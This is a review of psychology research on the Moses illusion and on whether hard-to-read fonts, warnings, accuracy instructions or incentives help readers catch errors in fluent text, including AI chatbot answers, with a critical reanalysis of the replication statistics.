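# Hard-to-read fonts, warnings and slowed reading as remedies for missed errors in fluent text

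## Why readers miss errors they could catch, and what a remedy must do

A semantic illusion is a failure to notice that a text contradicts something the reader already knows. Psychologists have studied it since 1981, first with trivia questions that contain a planted mistake and later with short stories. The lapse matters wherever people read smooth, confident prose that is sometimes wrong, which now includes answers from AI chatbots. Researchers and designers have tried remedies including a harder-to-read font, a warning, an instruction to look for errors, and a delay before the reader can act on the text. Each places some burden on the reader, and whether the burden is worthwhile depends a good deal on why readers miss the errors.

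### The Moses question

The standard example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" The usual answer is "two", even among people who know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson published the first study of this effect, *From Words to Meaning*, in 1981. They used four distorted questions, in which a related wrong term replaced the correct one, and told participants beforehand that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Despite this warning, participants who had the relevant knowledge answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020).

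In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark") for participants to judge true or false. Participants missed fewer of the distortions this time, 26.5%. The change of task, which removed the need to search for an answer, may not explain the whole drop, because the presentation changed too. Büttner (2002) tabulates the early experiments in *Moses and the Ark* and shows that the questions had appeared on a screen at five seconds a sentence, while the statements were in a booklet with one to a page. In a further experiment that varied the wrong name, more people missed the error when the name was closer in meaning to the right one, and the illusion vanished when the name was Nixon.

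The effect has held up well since. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, with "can't say" always among the options. The students answered 49% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong with them. In later experiments, the researchers paid participants for right answers, but this reduced the illusion only a little, so laziness is a poor explanation.

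### How a partial match lets an error through

Lynne Reder, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and her colleagues examined the other obvious explanations and rejected most of them. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) summarises the evidence. People were faster and made fewer mistakes when asked to overlook the error and answer the gist of a distorted question than when asked to reject the question, which is evidence against the idea that they notice the error and ignore it out of politeness. Word-by-word reading times showed that people spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error, which is evidence against the idea that they skip it. Studying the true sentences beforehand helped participants answer faster and know more of the answers, but it did not help them detect errors, so difficulty recalling the fact does not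 seem to explain the misses. Büttner's table gives a miss rate of 31% with prior study and 35% without.

The remaining explanation concerns the comparison between text and memory. On the partial-match account, readers accept a term that overlaps enough with what they remember, without checking every feature. Park and Reder, in a later chapter on the illusion, divide the process into two passes. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, called this version the best-supported explanation at the time. In rough outline, the words of the question call up the stored story of the ark, and the reader compares each term with that story quickly and loosely. How much overlap is enough depends on the situation. Moses is accepted because he and Noah are both bearded old men from the Bible with famous stories about water. Nixon has no such connection with the ark,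 so the reader detects a mismatch. Only a detected mismatch triggers the second pass, in which the reader carefully checks the name against memory and finds the error.

Kamas and colleagues describe the quick comparison as activation that spreads through a network of connected concepts. Readers are less likely to detect a wrong term when it has more and stronger links to the stored story. Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which participants read an ordinary-looking question before the distorted one. "What sea did Moses part?" brings to mind something that Moses does not share with Noah. After such questions, participants missed 30% of the distortions, compared with 41% or 42% after questions about shared features or unrelated matters. They were no more likely to reject undistorted questions.

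Loose matching serves readers well nearly all the time, because people seldom meet a fact in exactly the form in which they stored it. Kamas and colleagues cite the case of S., a man studied by the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria. S. had an extraordinarily exact memory, and he had trouble recognising faces and telephone voices because they kept changing. A remedy for missed errors has to work against a useful habit, which is a reason to expect modest results.

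Researchers still dispute whether people who fall for the Moses illusion have any sense of their error. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports experiments that collect two responses to each question, and it challenges the assumption that they have none. If that challenge is right, some readers may feel a faint doubt and override it, and a remedy might need only to make them act on that doubt.

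### Where a remedy can act

A remedy can act at several points in the two passes. It can make readers demand more overlap, so that they flag smaller mismatches. A general warning may do this, and so may a hard-to-read font if, as Song and Schwarz propose, the effort of reading makes the text feel less familiar. An instruction or a forced step can make readers check each claim in turn, including those they have not flagged. Coloured words can show readers where to look. A source or a correction next to the claim can supply the missing fact, so that readers need not rely on memory.

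Pointing readers to the place where an error occurs helps them catch it, but less than one would think. Kamas and colleagues printed the critical word in capitals, so that participants read about MOSES and the ark. Averaged over two experiments, people still missed 25% of the distortions, against 34% without capitals. They also rejected more of the sound questions when a word was in capitals (9% against 4% in one experiment, 6% against 4% in the other). The capitals always fell on the critical word, which no automatic highlighter can guarantee.

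### Errors that no amount of care will catch

All of this assumes that the reader knows the fact that exposes the error. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) describes people who overlook an error in a question and later show that they knew the right answer. A missed error is a semantic illusion only when the reader has that knowledge. Someone who accepts Moses because they have never heard of Noah has not failed to compare the question with what they know.

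Many experimenters therefore test what participants know and exclude the items each person did not know. In the experiments by Kamas and colleagues that included such a test, participants got between 76% and a little over 80% of the key facts right. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the facts behind their 40 questions on a separate sample of 120 people, who answered correctly 69.7% of the time, so some of the 49% error rate in their first experiment is probably due to participants not knowing the facts.

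The knowledge check is also flawed, because reading a distorted question can change the knowledge being measured. Kamas and colleagues report an unpublished experiment in which participants later had to name the right figure themselves. They gave the wrong name in 13.8% of cases after reading the distorted question, compared with 2.7% after the correct version and 3.3% after a version with no name in it. Someone who answers "Moses" on the check may therefore have known the right name before reading the distorted question. It also follows that merely reading an error can do harm, at least for the several minutes that the experiment covered.

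AI-written text contains both errors that readers could catch from what they already know and errors that they could catch only by checking a source, sometimes in the same paragraph. Suppose that a chatbot's summary of a lawsuit places the United States Supreme Court in New York and then misquotes a clause from a contract that the reader has never seen. Reading more closely can help the reader notice the wrong city, but finding the misquotation requires the contract. Suspicion helps with the misquotation only if it leads the reader to check. An experiment that finds no benefit from slower reading may therefore have tested it on errors that nobody could have spotted by reading alone.

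### More discerning, or only more suspicious

A remedy can also raise the number of errors caught without improving anyone's judgement. A reader who called every statement wrong would catch every error. The number caught depends on both sensitivity, which is how well a reader tells false statements from true ones, and response bias, which is how readily the reader calls any statement wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates the two.

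The calculation needs two proportions. Hits are the share of wrong statements that the reader calls wrong, and false alarms are the share of correct statements that the reader calls wrong. The usual measure of sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. A d' of zero means that the reader cannot tell true from false at all. The following figures are invented, to show how a warning could appear to work:

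| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 40% | 5% | −0.25 | −1.64 | 1.39 |
| With the warning | 60% | 12.7% | 0.25 | −1.14 | 1.39 |

The warned reader catches 50% more errors, but d' is unchanged, so the reader has become more suspicious without getting better at telling errors from correct text. If false alarms had stayed at 5% while hits rose to 60%, d' would have risen to about 1.90, which would have been a real improvement.

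The trade-off looks worse when most statements are correct, as they are in any usable text. Suppose, in another invented case, that ten of 100 statements are wrong. Without the warning, the reader catches four errors and doubts four or five sound statements. With it, the reader catches six errors and doubts eleven sound statements. The warning therefore adds about seven needless doubts for two more errors caught, and the share of doubts that land on a real error falls from nearly half to about a third. The warning may still be worthwhile. If the text gives drug doses, checking seven sound statements is a small burden compared with the harm of missing two wrong ones. But the reader could have got the same result without the warning, by deciding to be more suspicious, so nobody should mistake it for better reading.

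The invented figures are close to real ones from Kamas and colleagues, who had one group answer questions while watching for distortions and another group only watch. The watchers caught 62% of the distortions against 40%, and raised false alarms on 11% of the undistorted questions against 5%. The researchers calculated d' for each person, and it averaged 1.62 for the watchers and 1.70 for the others, a difference well within chance. Misses hardly differed either, at 38% and 37%. The people who had to answer could say "don't know", and did so for 19% of the distorted questions, whereas the watchers had to choose between two buttons. With 26 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain in sensitivity. Kamas and colleagues concede that a study with some 500 participants might have found one, though they think such a small gain would have meant little.

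### Four measures of a remedy

Judging a remedy fairly takes four measures. One is the share of errors caught, counted separately, where possible, for errors the reader had the knowledge to catch. That share is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms, which some well-known experiments did not collect. Brédart and Modolo compared sentences that stressed the wrong name, such as "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the ark", with versions that stressed another word. Büttner's table lists miss rates of 9.2% when the wrong name was stressed and 34.1% when it was not. Kamas and colleagues object that the design did not allow an analysis of response bias, so the drop could reflect better detection or just a greater readiness to reject stressed names.

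The third measure is time. The watchers in the experiment above took about a second longer per question than the people who also had to answer. That is a fifth to a quarter more time, which would be a substantial delay over a whole day's reading. The last measure is the reader's willingness to keep using the tool. Trivia experiments don't need to measure this because participants stay until the end of the session. Outside the laboratory, people can dismiss a warning, switch off a delay or move to a chatbot that has neither, and the remedy then no longer helps them catch errors.

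## Experiments with hard-to-read fonts

Changing the font is the easiest of these remedies to apply, since the words stay the same and the reader needs no instructions. Psychologists call the added difficulty disfluency, the opposite of processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to read and take in. The claim that disfluency helps people catch errors rests mainly on two small experiments published in 2008. Both found large effects, but bigger experiments with hard-to-read fonts have mostly found none, and one of those used the same question.

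### One distorted question in two fonts

Song and Schwarz compared black Arial with grey Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. They first asked ten undergraduates to each rate one of the fonts for ease of reading, on a scale from 1 to 7. Arial averaged 6.8 and Brush Script 4.2, so Brush Script was harder to read but still legible.

Their first main experiment had 32 undergraduates, each of whom saw only one of the fonts. The instructions told everyone to write "don't know" if they did not know an answer and "can't say" if a question was ill-formed, and gave the example "Why was President Gerald Ford forced to resign his office?" (Ford never resigned). So all the participants were alert to ill-formed questions from the start, whatever their font. They first answered a sound question, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, and then the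 question about Moses and the ark.

In Arial, 15 of 17 people answered "2" to the Moses question (88%). In Brush Script, 8 of 15 did (53%), and "can't say" answers rose from one to six. The difference in "2" answers is 35 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 17 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 15) ≈ 0.15

and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 5 points to about 64. The data are therefore compatible with a font that hardly matters and with one that rescues most of the people who would otherwise miss the error. Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, gives p = .049. One more "2" in the hard-font group would have taken the result past the usual .05 threshold.

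The hard font also seemed to do harm. By coincidence, the counts for the sound question were the same: 15 of 17 people correctly named Switzerland in Arial and 8 of 15 in Brush Script. Nobody called the question ill-formed, so there were no false alarms in the strict sense. The other seven people in the hard-font group named another country (four) or wrote "don't know" (three), compared with one of each in Arial. If "can't say" counts as the right answer to the Moses question, the hard font's gain on that question was offset by its loss on the sound one, and people gave right answers 47% of the time in either font.

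In the second experiment, 60 undergraduates answered a different distorted question, "In the biblical story, what was Joshua swallowed by?" (It was Jonah who was swallowed.) In the easy font, 14 of 30 people (47%) gave answers such as "whale" or "fish", compared with 7 of 30 (23%) in the hard font. Song and Schwarz report a p-value below .04 for this difference, but an ordinary comparison of two proportions gives about .06. The number who answered "can't say" rose from 7 to 12, which could easily be due to chance. A third of the participants said they did not know the answer, which left fewer people who could have fallen for the illusion. Correct answers to the Switzerland question fell from 19 to 15, which could also be due to chance.

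Song and Schwarz combined the two experiments and found that both the benefit on distorted questions and the loss on the undistorted one were statistically reliable. The very small p-values they report are probably too small, because the combined analysis builds on test statistics from the separate experiments that are higher than the ordinary calculation gives.

### Why difficulty might make readers doubt

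Song and Schwarz accept the partial-match account but treat overlap with memory as only one source of a more general feeling of familiarity. Familiar things are usually easy to process, so people take ease as a sign of familiarity, even when the ease comes only from the print. In earlier work that they cite, people more often judged statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" to be true when the colour of the type made them easy to read. People also more readily believed that "woes unite foes" than the same claim in words that did not rhyme.

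People scrutinize a claim less when it feels familiar, because it seems like something others believe. On this explanation, a hard-to-read font removes that familiarity, and people stop trusting the first answer that comes to mind. If so, a writer who wanted readers to miss an error would do best to print it clearly, although Song and Schwarz point out that most people would advise hiding it.

A simpler explanation is that hard print makes people look at each word for longer. Song and Schwarz reply that extra attention should not have made anyone worse at the Switzerland question, whereas distrust of a first answer should help when that answer is wrong and hurt when it is right, which is the pattern they found. Their argument depends on the drop in performance on the Switzerland question being real, and that drop was clear in only one of their experiments. Hard print could also hurt performance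 because people who have to decipher "cuckoo clocks" may have less of the clue to work with.

If a hard-to-read font helps because the difficulty feels like unfamiliarity, the benefit should disappear once readers attribute the difficulty to the print, as Song and Schwarz say. If it helps by making people look longer, knowing the cause should make little difference. An experiment could test these explanations by telling half the participants that the font was hard to read, but Song and Schwarz did not run one.

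### A student replication in San Diego

In December 2024 four students at the University of California San Diego repeated the first experiment online as coursework and described it in a joint report, *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024). They registered their plan in advance and paid 52 people a dollar each through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They calculated that the original experiment, with 32 participants, had about a 60% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, and that 52 participants would raise the chance to 80%. Both chances were lower if the true effect is smaller, as is common when a first result comes from so few people.

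The students reported that 23 of 25 people (92%) who read the question in Arial answered "2", compared with 18 of 26 (69%) who read it in Brush Script (p = .04). They concluded that the main finding had replicated.

That p-value depends on how one person was counted. The students had added a question about whether Noah or Moses built the ark, and they excluded one member of the Arial group from the main analysis for getting it wrong. Their plan allowed them to exclude only people who did not finish. Excluding someone who lacked the knowledge is sensible, but their code removed the person from the group total without removing their answer from the count of "2" answers. If that person answered "2", which is likely for someone who thinks Moses built the ark, the correct figure is 22 of 25, and p rises to about .10. With everyone included, the comparison is 23 of 26 (88%) in the Arial group against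 18 of 26 (69%) in the other, and p is about .09. The result points in the same direction as the original, but it is weaker evidence than the reports suggest.

The students also wrote individual reports on the same data, and these differ. The fullest, by Boskovic (2024), is *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*. It includes the results for the sound question, which 13 of 26 people in Arial and 15 of 26 in Brush Script answered with Switzerland, so the hard font did no visible harm. Only one person in Arial and three in Brush Script wrote "can't say", but four more in Brush Script showed in their own words that they had noticed the error, for example by objecting that Moses did not build an ark. If these count as detections, the hard font raised detection from 4% to 27%. Monteiro (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, wrongly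 reports all seven Brush Script answers as "can't say". The joint report gives only the main comparison and omits the Switzerland result.

Kwon (2024), whose report has the same title as Boskovic's, lists both the Switzerland result and the "can't say" result as failures to replicate. He adds that Schwarz had advised the team to keep the instructions visible beside each question, as on the original paper form, but they could not do this online, so participants saw the alert only once, at the start. The software also failed to record who had seen which font, so the students asked participants to type the font's name, disguised this as an attention check, and entered the data by hand. It is unclear from the reports whether participants typed the name before they reached the Moses question. If they did, the request drew their attention to the font, which on Song and Schwarz's account should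 have weakened the effect.

This is unrefereed student work, but the students would presumably have posted their reports whatever they found, which is an advantage over many small published studies. The most useful result may be the one on the sound question. Across the two original experiments and this one, 47 of 73 people (64%) named Switzerland in the easy font and 38 of 71 (54%) in the hard font, a difference that chance could easily produce. Without a dependable drop in correct answers to sound questions, there is less reason to worry that hard fonts do harm. But Song and Schwarz also lose their main argument against the simpler explanation that hard print just makes people look longer.

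### The same question without an alert

An appendix to *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) reports a much larger test of the Moses question. Meyer and Frederick put it to 539 people waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston in 2012, as the third item in a packet of surveys. Some people got a normal font and others a hard-to-read one, and nobody got any hint that a question might be faulty. In the normal font, 69% answered "2", compared with 66% in the hard-to-read one. Another 17% and 16%, respectively, answered "0", which is arguably correct because Moses took no animals.

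The table below shows the four comparisons. The San Diego row includes all 52 participants, and the Boston interval assumes two groups of about equal size.

| Question and setting | People | Alerted beforehand | Illusion answers, easy font | Illusion answers, hard font | Reduction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, students, 2008 | 32 | Yes | 88% | 53% | 35 (5 to 64) |
| Joshua, students, 2008 | 60 | Yes | 47% | 23% | 23 (0 to 47) |
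| Moses, online, 2024 | 52 | Yes | 88% | 69% | 19 (−2 to 41) |
| Moses, Boston crowd, 2012 | 539 | No | 69% | 66% | 3 (−5 to 11) |

Weighted by precision, the three small experiments show an average reduction of about 24 points, with an interval of 10 to 38, which the Boston interval barely overlaps. Chance, selective publication and the alert could each account for part of the gap. Small experiments tend to be published when their results are striking. And a person who has just read that some questions are ill-formed can make use of a vague feeling that something is wrong, whereas a person filling in a survey before a fireworks display may ignore it.

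The Boston survey also gave people no obvious way to report an error. Some people who noticed that Moses was the wrong name may have written "2" anyway, which would hide part of any benefit. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Kamas and colleagues found evidence against politeness as the cause of the illusion.

An experiment that varied both the font and the alert would settle much of this, but nobody seems to have published one, or a replication with a long list of distorted questions. All four comparisons above rest on a single distorted question per person, which is inefficient. An experiment of that kind would need about 385 people per font to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in misses from 50% to 40%, and it still wouldn't show whether the effect extends to other questions or lasts past the first few lines. Allen and colleagues suggest hiding the Moses question among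 20 or 30 others, which would also make the purpose of the odd font harder to guess.

### Hard fonts and counterintuitive problems

Researchers have far more data on a related question, whether hard-to-read fonts help people solve problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Interest began with a 2007 paper by Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre, who gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Students who read the problems in small, pale grey italics solved an average of 2.45 of the three, against 1.90 for students who read them in a normal font. The researchers argued that people mistook the difficulty of reading the print for difficulty in the problems and so thought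 harder.

By 2015, more than 130 academic articles and at least three bestselling books had cited the result. Meyer and colleagues then pooled it with 16 attempts to repeat it, including 13 of their own. Among the 7,367 participants, the average score was 1.43 with a normal font and 1.42 with a hard-to-read one. The 95% interval for the effect of a hard-to-read font ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. Only the original experiment found significantly higher scores with the hard-to-read font, and results across the 17 experiments varied no more than expected by chance. The pooled analysis would almost certainly have detected an effect a quarter the size of the original.

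The original result came almost entirely from one problem: if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100? (The answer is five minutes.) Four of 20 students solved it in the normal font, and 16 of 20 did in the hard-to-read font. The hard-font group did slightly worse on the bat-and-ball problem. Meyer and colleagues had data from 300 other Princeton students, half of whom solved the widget problem, so the normal-font group's 20% looks like a chance result. If half of that group had solved it, the original p-value would have been .36 instead of .03.

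Alter and his colleagues later proposed that a hard font helps only people able to benefit from more thought. Meyer and colleagues found no sign of this among Yale undergraduates, or among people who did well on a standard intelligence test. They also found that the font's effect did not differ between paper and screen, between laboratory and public places, or between people who had seen the problems before and people who had not. They warn that outside a laboratory, people who can look at a questionnaire before agreeing to fill it in may decline an ugly one, and those who stay will be more motivated. A hard font could then seem to improve performance only because the least interested people had declined to take part.

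Another part of the 2007 work used syllogisms, short arguments in which a believable conclusion may not follow from the premises. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated published experiments, tested this effect. According to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the original difference was 0.64 standard deviations in favour of the hard-to-read font. The replication found a difference of 0.03 in favour of the easy-to-read font, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.01, where negative values favour the easy-to-read font. Meyer and colleagues count five earlier attempts at related syllogism experiments, of which one succeeded and four failed.

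A few experiments did find positive effects, but these were so small that they would be of little use as a remedy even if they were real. Meyer and Frederick asked people to bet on American football games, where most gamblers overrate the favourite. Across more than 12,000 bets, 61.5% backed the favourite with a normal font and 60.0% with a hard-to-read one. The difference vanished when they asked people to choose between the two teams. In *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) studied the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. They found no reliable effect of the font on four such problems, though they did report a reduction in a large sample.

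### Memory and proofreading

Hard-to-read fonts once looked more promising for memory than for reasoning. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues cited six studies in which such fonts helped people remember what they had read, and two in which they did not. They suggested that slower reading might benefit memory without improving reasoning. In 2018, a team at RMIT University in Australia released Sans Forgetica, a deliberately hard-to-read font that they said could boost memory. The British Psychological Society describes its enthusiastic reception and the disappointing tests that followed. *Reading Information in "Sans Forgetica" Does Not Help People to Learn* (Hall, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments. People found the font harder to read than Arial, but they did not remember more.

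Discover's *How Fonts Affect Learning and Memory* applies the same reasoning to errors, saying that the slower pace of hard print may make readers likelier to spot mistakes in a text. The closest test of that claim on running text, Cushing and Bodner's *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)* (2022), went against it. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) adds that participants rated reading aloud and reading silently as equally effective, even just after they had done much better aloud. Readers' sense of what helps them is evidently a poor guide, so a tool that asks users whether a new font made them more careful may get a misleading answer.

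Proofreaders may do better when the text is easier to read. Mouthaan and Vitello (2022) reviewed the research for Cambridge University Press & Assessment in *What impacts success in proofreading?* They found fairly consistent evidence that larger characters, up to a point, and wider line spacing help people find errors, but much less consistent evidence about fonts. The literature is small, so they relied partly on studies of ordinary reading. Still, several of the hard-to-read fonts in the experiments above were smaller as well as fainter than the normal ones, and on this evidence smaller type should make proofreading worse.

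Proofreading is only a partial guide to semantic illusions because it covers spelling and grammar as well as meaning. A reader can catch "teh" without knowing anything about the subject, but has to remember the story of the ark to notice that a question names Moses instead of Noah. A hard-to-read font could help with one kind of error and not the other.

### What carries over to noticing a wrong name

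Hard fonts failed to help people solve counterintuitive problems, but they might still help people detect errors, because the tasks differ. To solve the bat-and-ball problem, a person must doubt the answer of 10 cents and then work out the right one. Many people cannot work it out, so a font that made them doubtful might leave their scores unchanged. With the Moses question, anyone who knows the story and doubts the name has little left to do, so doubt may help more there.

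In two of their experiments, Meyer and colleagues told people after the test that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. With that help, 2,145 people solved all three problems, so they had the ability and had lacked, at most, doubt about their first answers. If hard print creates doubt, these people should have scored higher in the hard font on their first attempt. They averaged 2.45, against 2.46 in the normal font. Across the four experiments that measured time, the hard font slowed people from 50 seconds to 53 but did not improve their answers. Meyer and colleagues also cite a study in which people with the hard font were no less confident in their answers. These findings count against Song and Schwarz's explanation, that difficulty makes people distrust whatever comes to mind first, more directly than against their results.

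Their results could still hold for another reason. The Moses question contains a wrong word, whereas the bat-and-ball problem is worded correctly and the mistake is in the reader's inference. Print that forces people to read word by word might help them notice a wrong name without making them more doubtful in general. However, the reading times that Kamas and colleagues summarise give no sign that people miss the error by hurrying past the word, so looking at "Moses" for longer may achieve little unless the reader also has a reason to check it.

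The alert may supply that reason. In every experiment where a hard font reduced the illusion, researchers had told people beforehand to expect faulty questions. People in the Boston survey and in nearly all the studies of reasoning problems got no such warning. A hard font may remind people of a suspicion they already have without being able to create one. This explanation fits the results so far, but it is a guess made after seeing them, and three small experiments are weak evidence. If it is right, a designer who switches to a hard font without telling readers that the text may contain errors should expect roughly the same result Meyer and Frederick found in Boston.

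A permanent hard-to-read font should also lose its benefit over time. People in the experiments read only one or two questions in an unfamiliar font, but someone whose AI chatbot always answered in grey Brush Script would know within minutes why the text was hard to read. According to Song and Schwarz, difficulty that readers attribute to the print no longer makes the content feel unfamiliar. The font would still be annoying, and few readers would put up with it for long. Designers who tried garbling AI text later dropped the idea.

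## Experiments with warnings and instructions to find errors

A hard-to-read font may help only people who already expect faulty questions. The warning that creates this expectation is simpler to add than a new font, and it might produce most of the improvement in error detection. Psychologists know roughly how many errors people miss despite a warning, but much less about how many more errors they would miss without one, because nearly every Moses experiment since Erickson and Mattson's has warned all participants.

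A comparison between separate studies gives no sign that warnings protect readers strongly. With an easy font, the Moses question fooled a smaller share of the unwarned crowd in Boston than of the warned students whom Song and Schwarz tested. The people and settings differed too much to conclude that warnings backfire.

### Overlooking errors or reporting them

Reder and Kusbit's five experiments, published in 1991, came closest to comparing people who were warned about errors with people who weren't. They told some participants to answer the gist of each question and ignore minor inconsistencies, which made "two" the right answer to the Moses question. They told others to take each question literally and respond "can't say" if it was distorted. The list of questions was long enough that Kamas and colleagues later reused 45 pairs from it, each with an undistorted version and a distorted one.

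In the first experiment in Büttner's table, people who answered the gist of the questions were right 76% of the time. People who took the questions literally were right 62% of the time when a question contained few terms connected with the answer, and 42% when it contained many. Extra details from the ark story apparently made the wrong name harder to catch, as the partial-match account predicts. Across the five experiments, people with the literal instructions missed between 24% and 35% of the distortions. The table gives no false-alarm rates.

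Reder and Kusbit tested whether careless reading or failed recall explains missed errors, and their results limit what a warning could achieve. In the fourth experiment, participants displayed each question one word at a time. They read more slowly on the questions they got wrong, and they spent longer on the wrong name than on the other content words. A warning that only made them read more slowly would probably have helped them little.

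In the fifth experiment, some participants studied the true facts first. Correct responses under the literal instructions rose from 53% to 74%, but misses, in which people accepted the wrong name, fell only from 29% to 24%. Most of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have said "don't know". Misses remained common even though people spent longer on the wrong name after studying.

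Speckmann and Unkelbach see a weakness in the comparison between the two tasks, because it depends on people remembering their instructions and continuing to follow them. Answering the gist of a question is also close to what people do anyway, so that task might be easier whether or not they notice the errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach printed "can't say" among the options under every question partly to keep reminding students of the instructions. Those instructions warned that "it is possible that some questions appear that cannot be answered", but the students still accepted about half of the distorted questions.

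### Asking for accuracy

Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) varied how strongly their instructions stressed accuracy. Their Dutch participants had to decide whether each question was accurately phrased. According to Büttner's table, participants missed 32.9% of the distortions when told to balance speed and accuracy, and 18.3% when told to put accuracy first. No other plain instruction in these experiments had so large an effect. Büttner comments that people can control their ability to detect errors, but find it difficult even in favourable conditions.

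The table doesn't report false alarms for this experiment, so the improvement could simply reflect greater suspicion of all questions. If people given the balanced instructions wrongly rejected 5% of the sound questions, a rise to about 12% under the accuracy instructions would account for the whole drop in misses, with no change in sensitivity. Such a rise is quite plausible, since Kamas and colleagues observed one of about that size when they changed the task.

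### Putting the wrong word in focus

Brédart and Modolo (1988) cut misses by almost three quarters just by stressing the wrong name in French sentences that people judged true or false. When the sentence is "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the ark", readers take for granted that somebody took the animals and judge whether it was Moses. When it is "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the ark", they take Moses for granted and judge the number, which is correct.

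Brédart and Docquier (1989) printed the wrong name in underlined capitals without changing the grammar. People missed 13.5% of the errors, compared with 31.7% when another word was underlined. Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to underline false information in short expository paragraphs. This task is closer to ordinary checking, although the false statements were not strictly semantic illusions. Even though they had nothing else to do, people missed 20% of the errors in main clauses and 31% of those in subordinate clauses.

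Focus is of limited use as a remedy because someone has to know which word is wrong before they can move it to the front of the sentence. The finding is more useful to people checking a text, because readers are most likely to miss errors in background clauses, where the writer treats the information as already settled.

Brédart and Modolo did not test matching sentences with the correct name, Noah, so their results cannot show whether emphasis helps people tell wrong names from right ones or makes them more suspicious of any name.

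### Better judgement or more suspicion

Kamas and colleagues designed experiments to separate these possibilities. They told everyone to say "can't say" when a question literally had no answer, and gave the example of a question asking on which holiday people top a tree with a bunny rabbit. In their second experiment, each person answered 66 questions, some distorted and some undistorted, and saw the correct response on the screen after each one.

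In this experiment, one group only watched for distortions while the other also answered the questions, and d' hardly differed between them. A′, a second measure of sensitivity, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It was slightly higher in the group that only watched for distortions (0.827 against 0.792), but this difference could also be due to chance.

Response bias did differ. The researchers measured it with an index that combines the two proportions:

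bias = [(1 − hits)(1 − false alarms) − hits × false alarms] / [(1 − hits)(1 − false alarms) + hits × false alarms]

On this scale, zero means no bias either way, and values near 1 mean great reluctance to call a question distorted. People told to do nothing but look for errors averaged 0.573 and the other group averaged 0.889, a difference well beyond chance. The instruction made people readier to say "distorted", though they were still reluctant on average. It did not make them measurably better at telling distorted questions from sound ones.

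Even the change in bias may be partly due to the response options, because only the other group could say "don't know", which they did for 23% of the sound questions. Both groups had the same warning, so the experiment cannot show what effect the warning itself had. It shows only that the warning was no more effective when participants did not have to answer the questions.

Kamas and colleagues also ran a small test of instructions in their experiments with capital letters. They told participants that capitals might help them decide whether a question was distorted, but did not guarantee that it was. In a repeat with 36 people, roughly half did not receive this explanation, which made no difference to their accuracy. Capitals reliably raised A′ in both experiments, but d' fell slightly in one (from 2.34 to 2.23) and rose slightly in the other (from 2.43 to 2.54). The measures may disagree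 because false alarms were so rare. With fewer than 20 sound questions per condition, many people probably had no false alarms, and d' then has no finite value without an adjustment. The evidence that capitals make people more suspicious is therefore firmer than the evidence that they sharpen judgement, which depends on the measure used.

These results are more discouraging given that distortions were common and participants learned after every question whether they had missed one. They may have improved during the session in ways the averages would not show, but in the second experiment they still missed more than a third of the errors overall, despite dozens of corrections. Newspaper readers meet far fewer errors and seldom find out which ones they missed.

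### Paying people to be careful

Perhaps people can check properly but do not bother. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in two experiments with 613 students, who each answered 40 questions, half of which were distorted. Everyone received €4. Some students also gained 15 or 30 cents for each right answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, with no penalty for "don't know". A perfect score at the higher rate earned another €12.

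Students accepted 45% of the distorted questions without a reward and 39% at the higher reward rate, a difference of about one question in 20. The researchers estimated that this reduction of one question cost roughly €4 per student. The effect was reliable in the first experiment and in the pooled data, but not in the second experiment alone.

The money also did little to improve detection. The share of distortions that students reported rose only from 44% to 46%, and false alarms stayed at 11%. The d' calculated from the group averages was about 1.1 with or without the reward. Students who could lose money were more cautious about committing to an answer. More than half of the drop in the usual kind of wrong answer was offset by a rise in "don't know", the safe choice.

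Speckmann and Unkelbach worried that students might confuse "can't say" with "don't know", so in the second money experiment they replaced "can't say" with "This question can't be answered in this form". Students accepted 39% of the distorted questions, compared with 44% in the first experiment, and false alarms did not rise. The two wordings went to separate samples, so a difference between the students could explain the drop, but a clear way to object is easy to provide.

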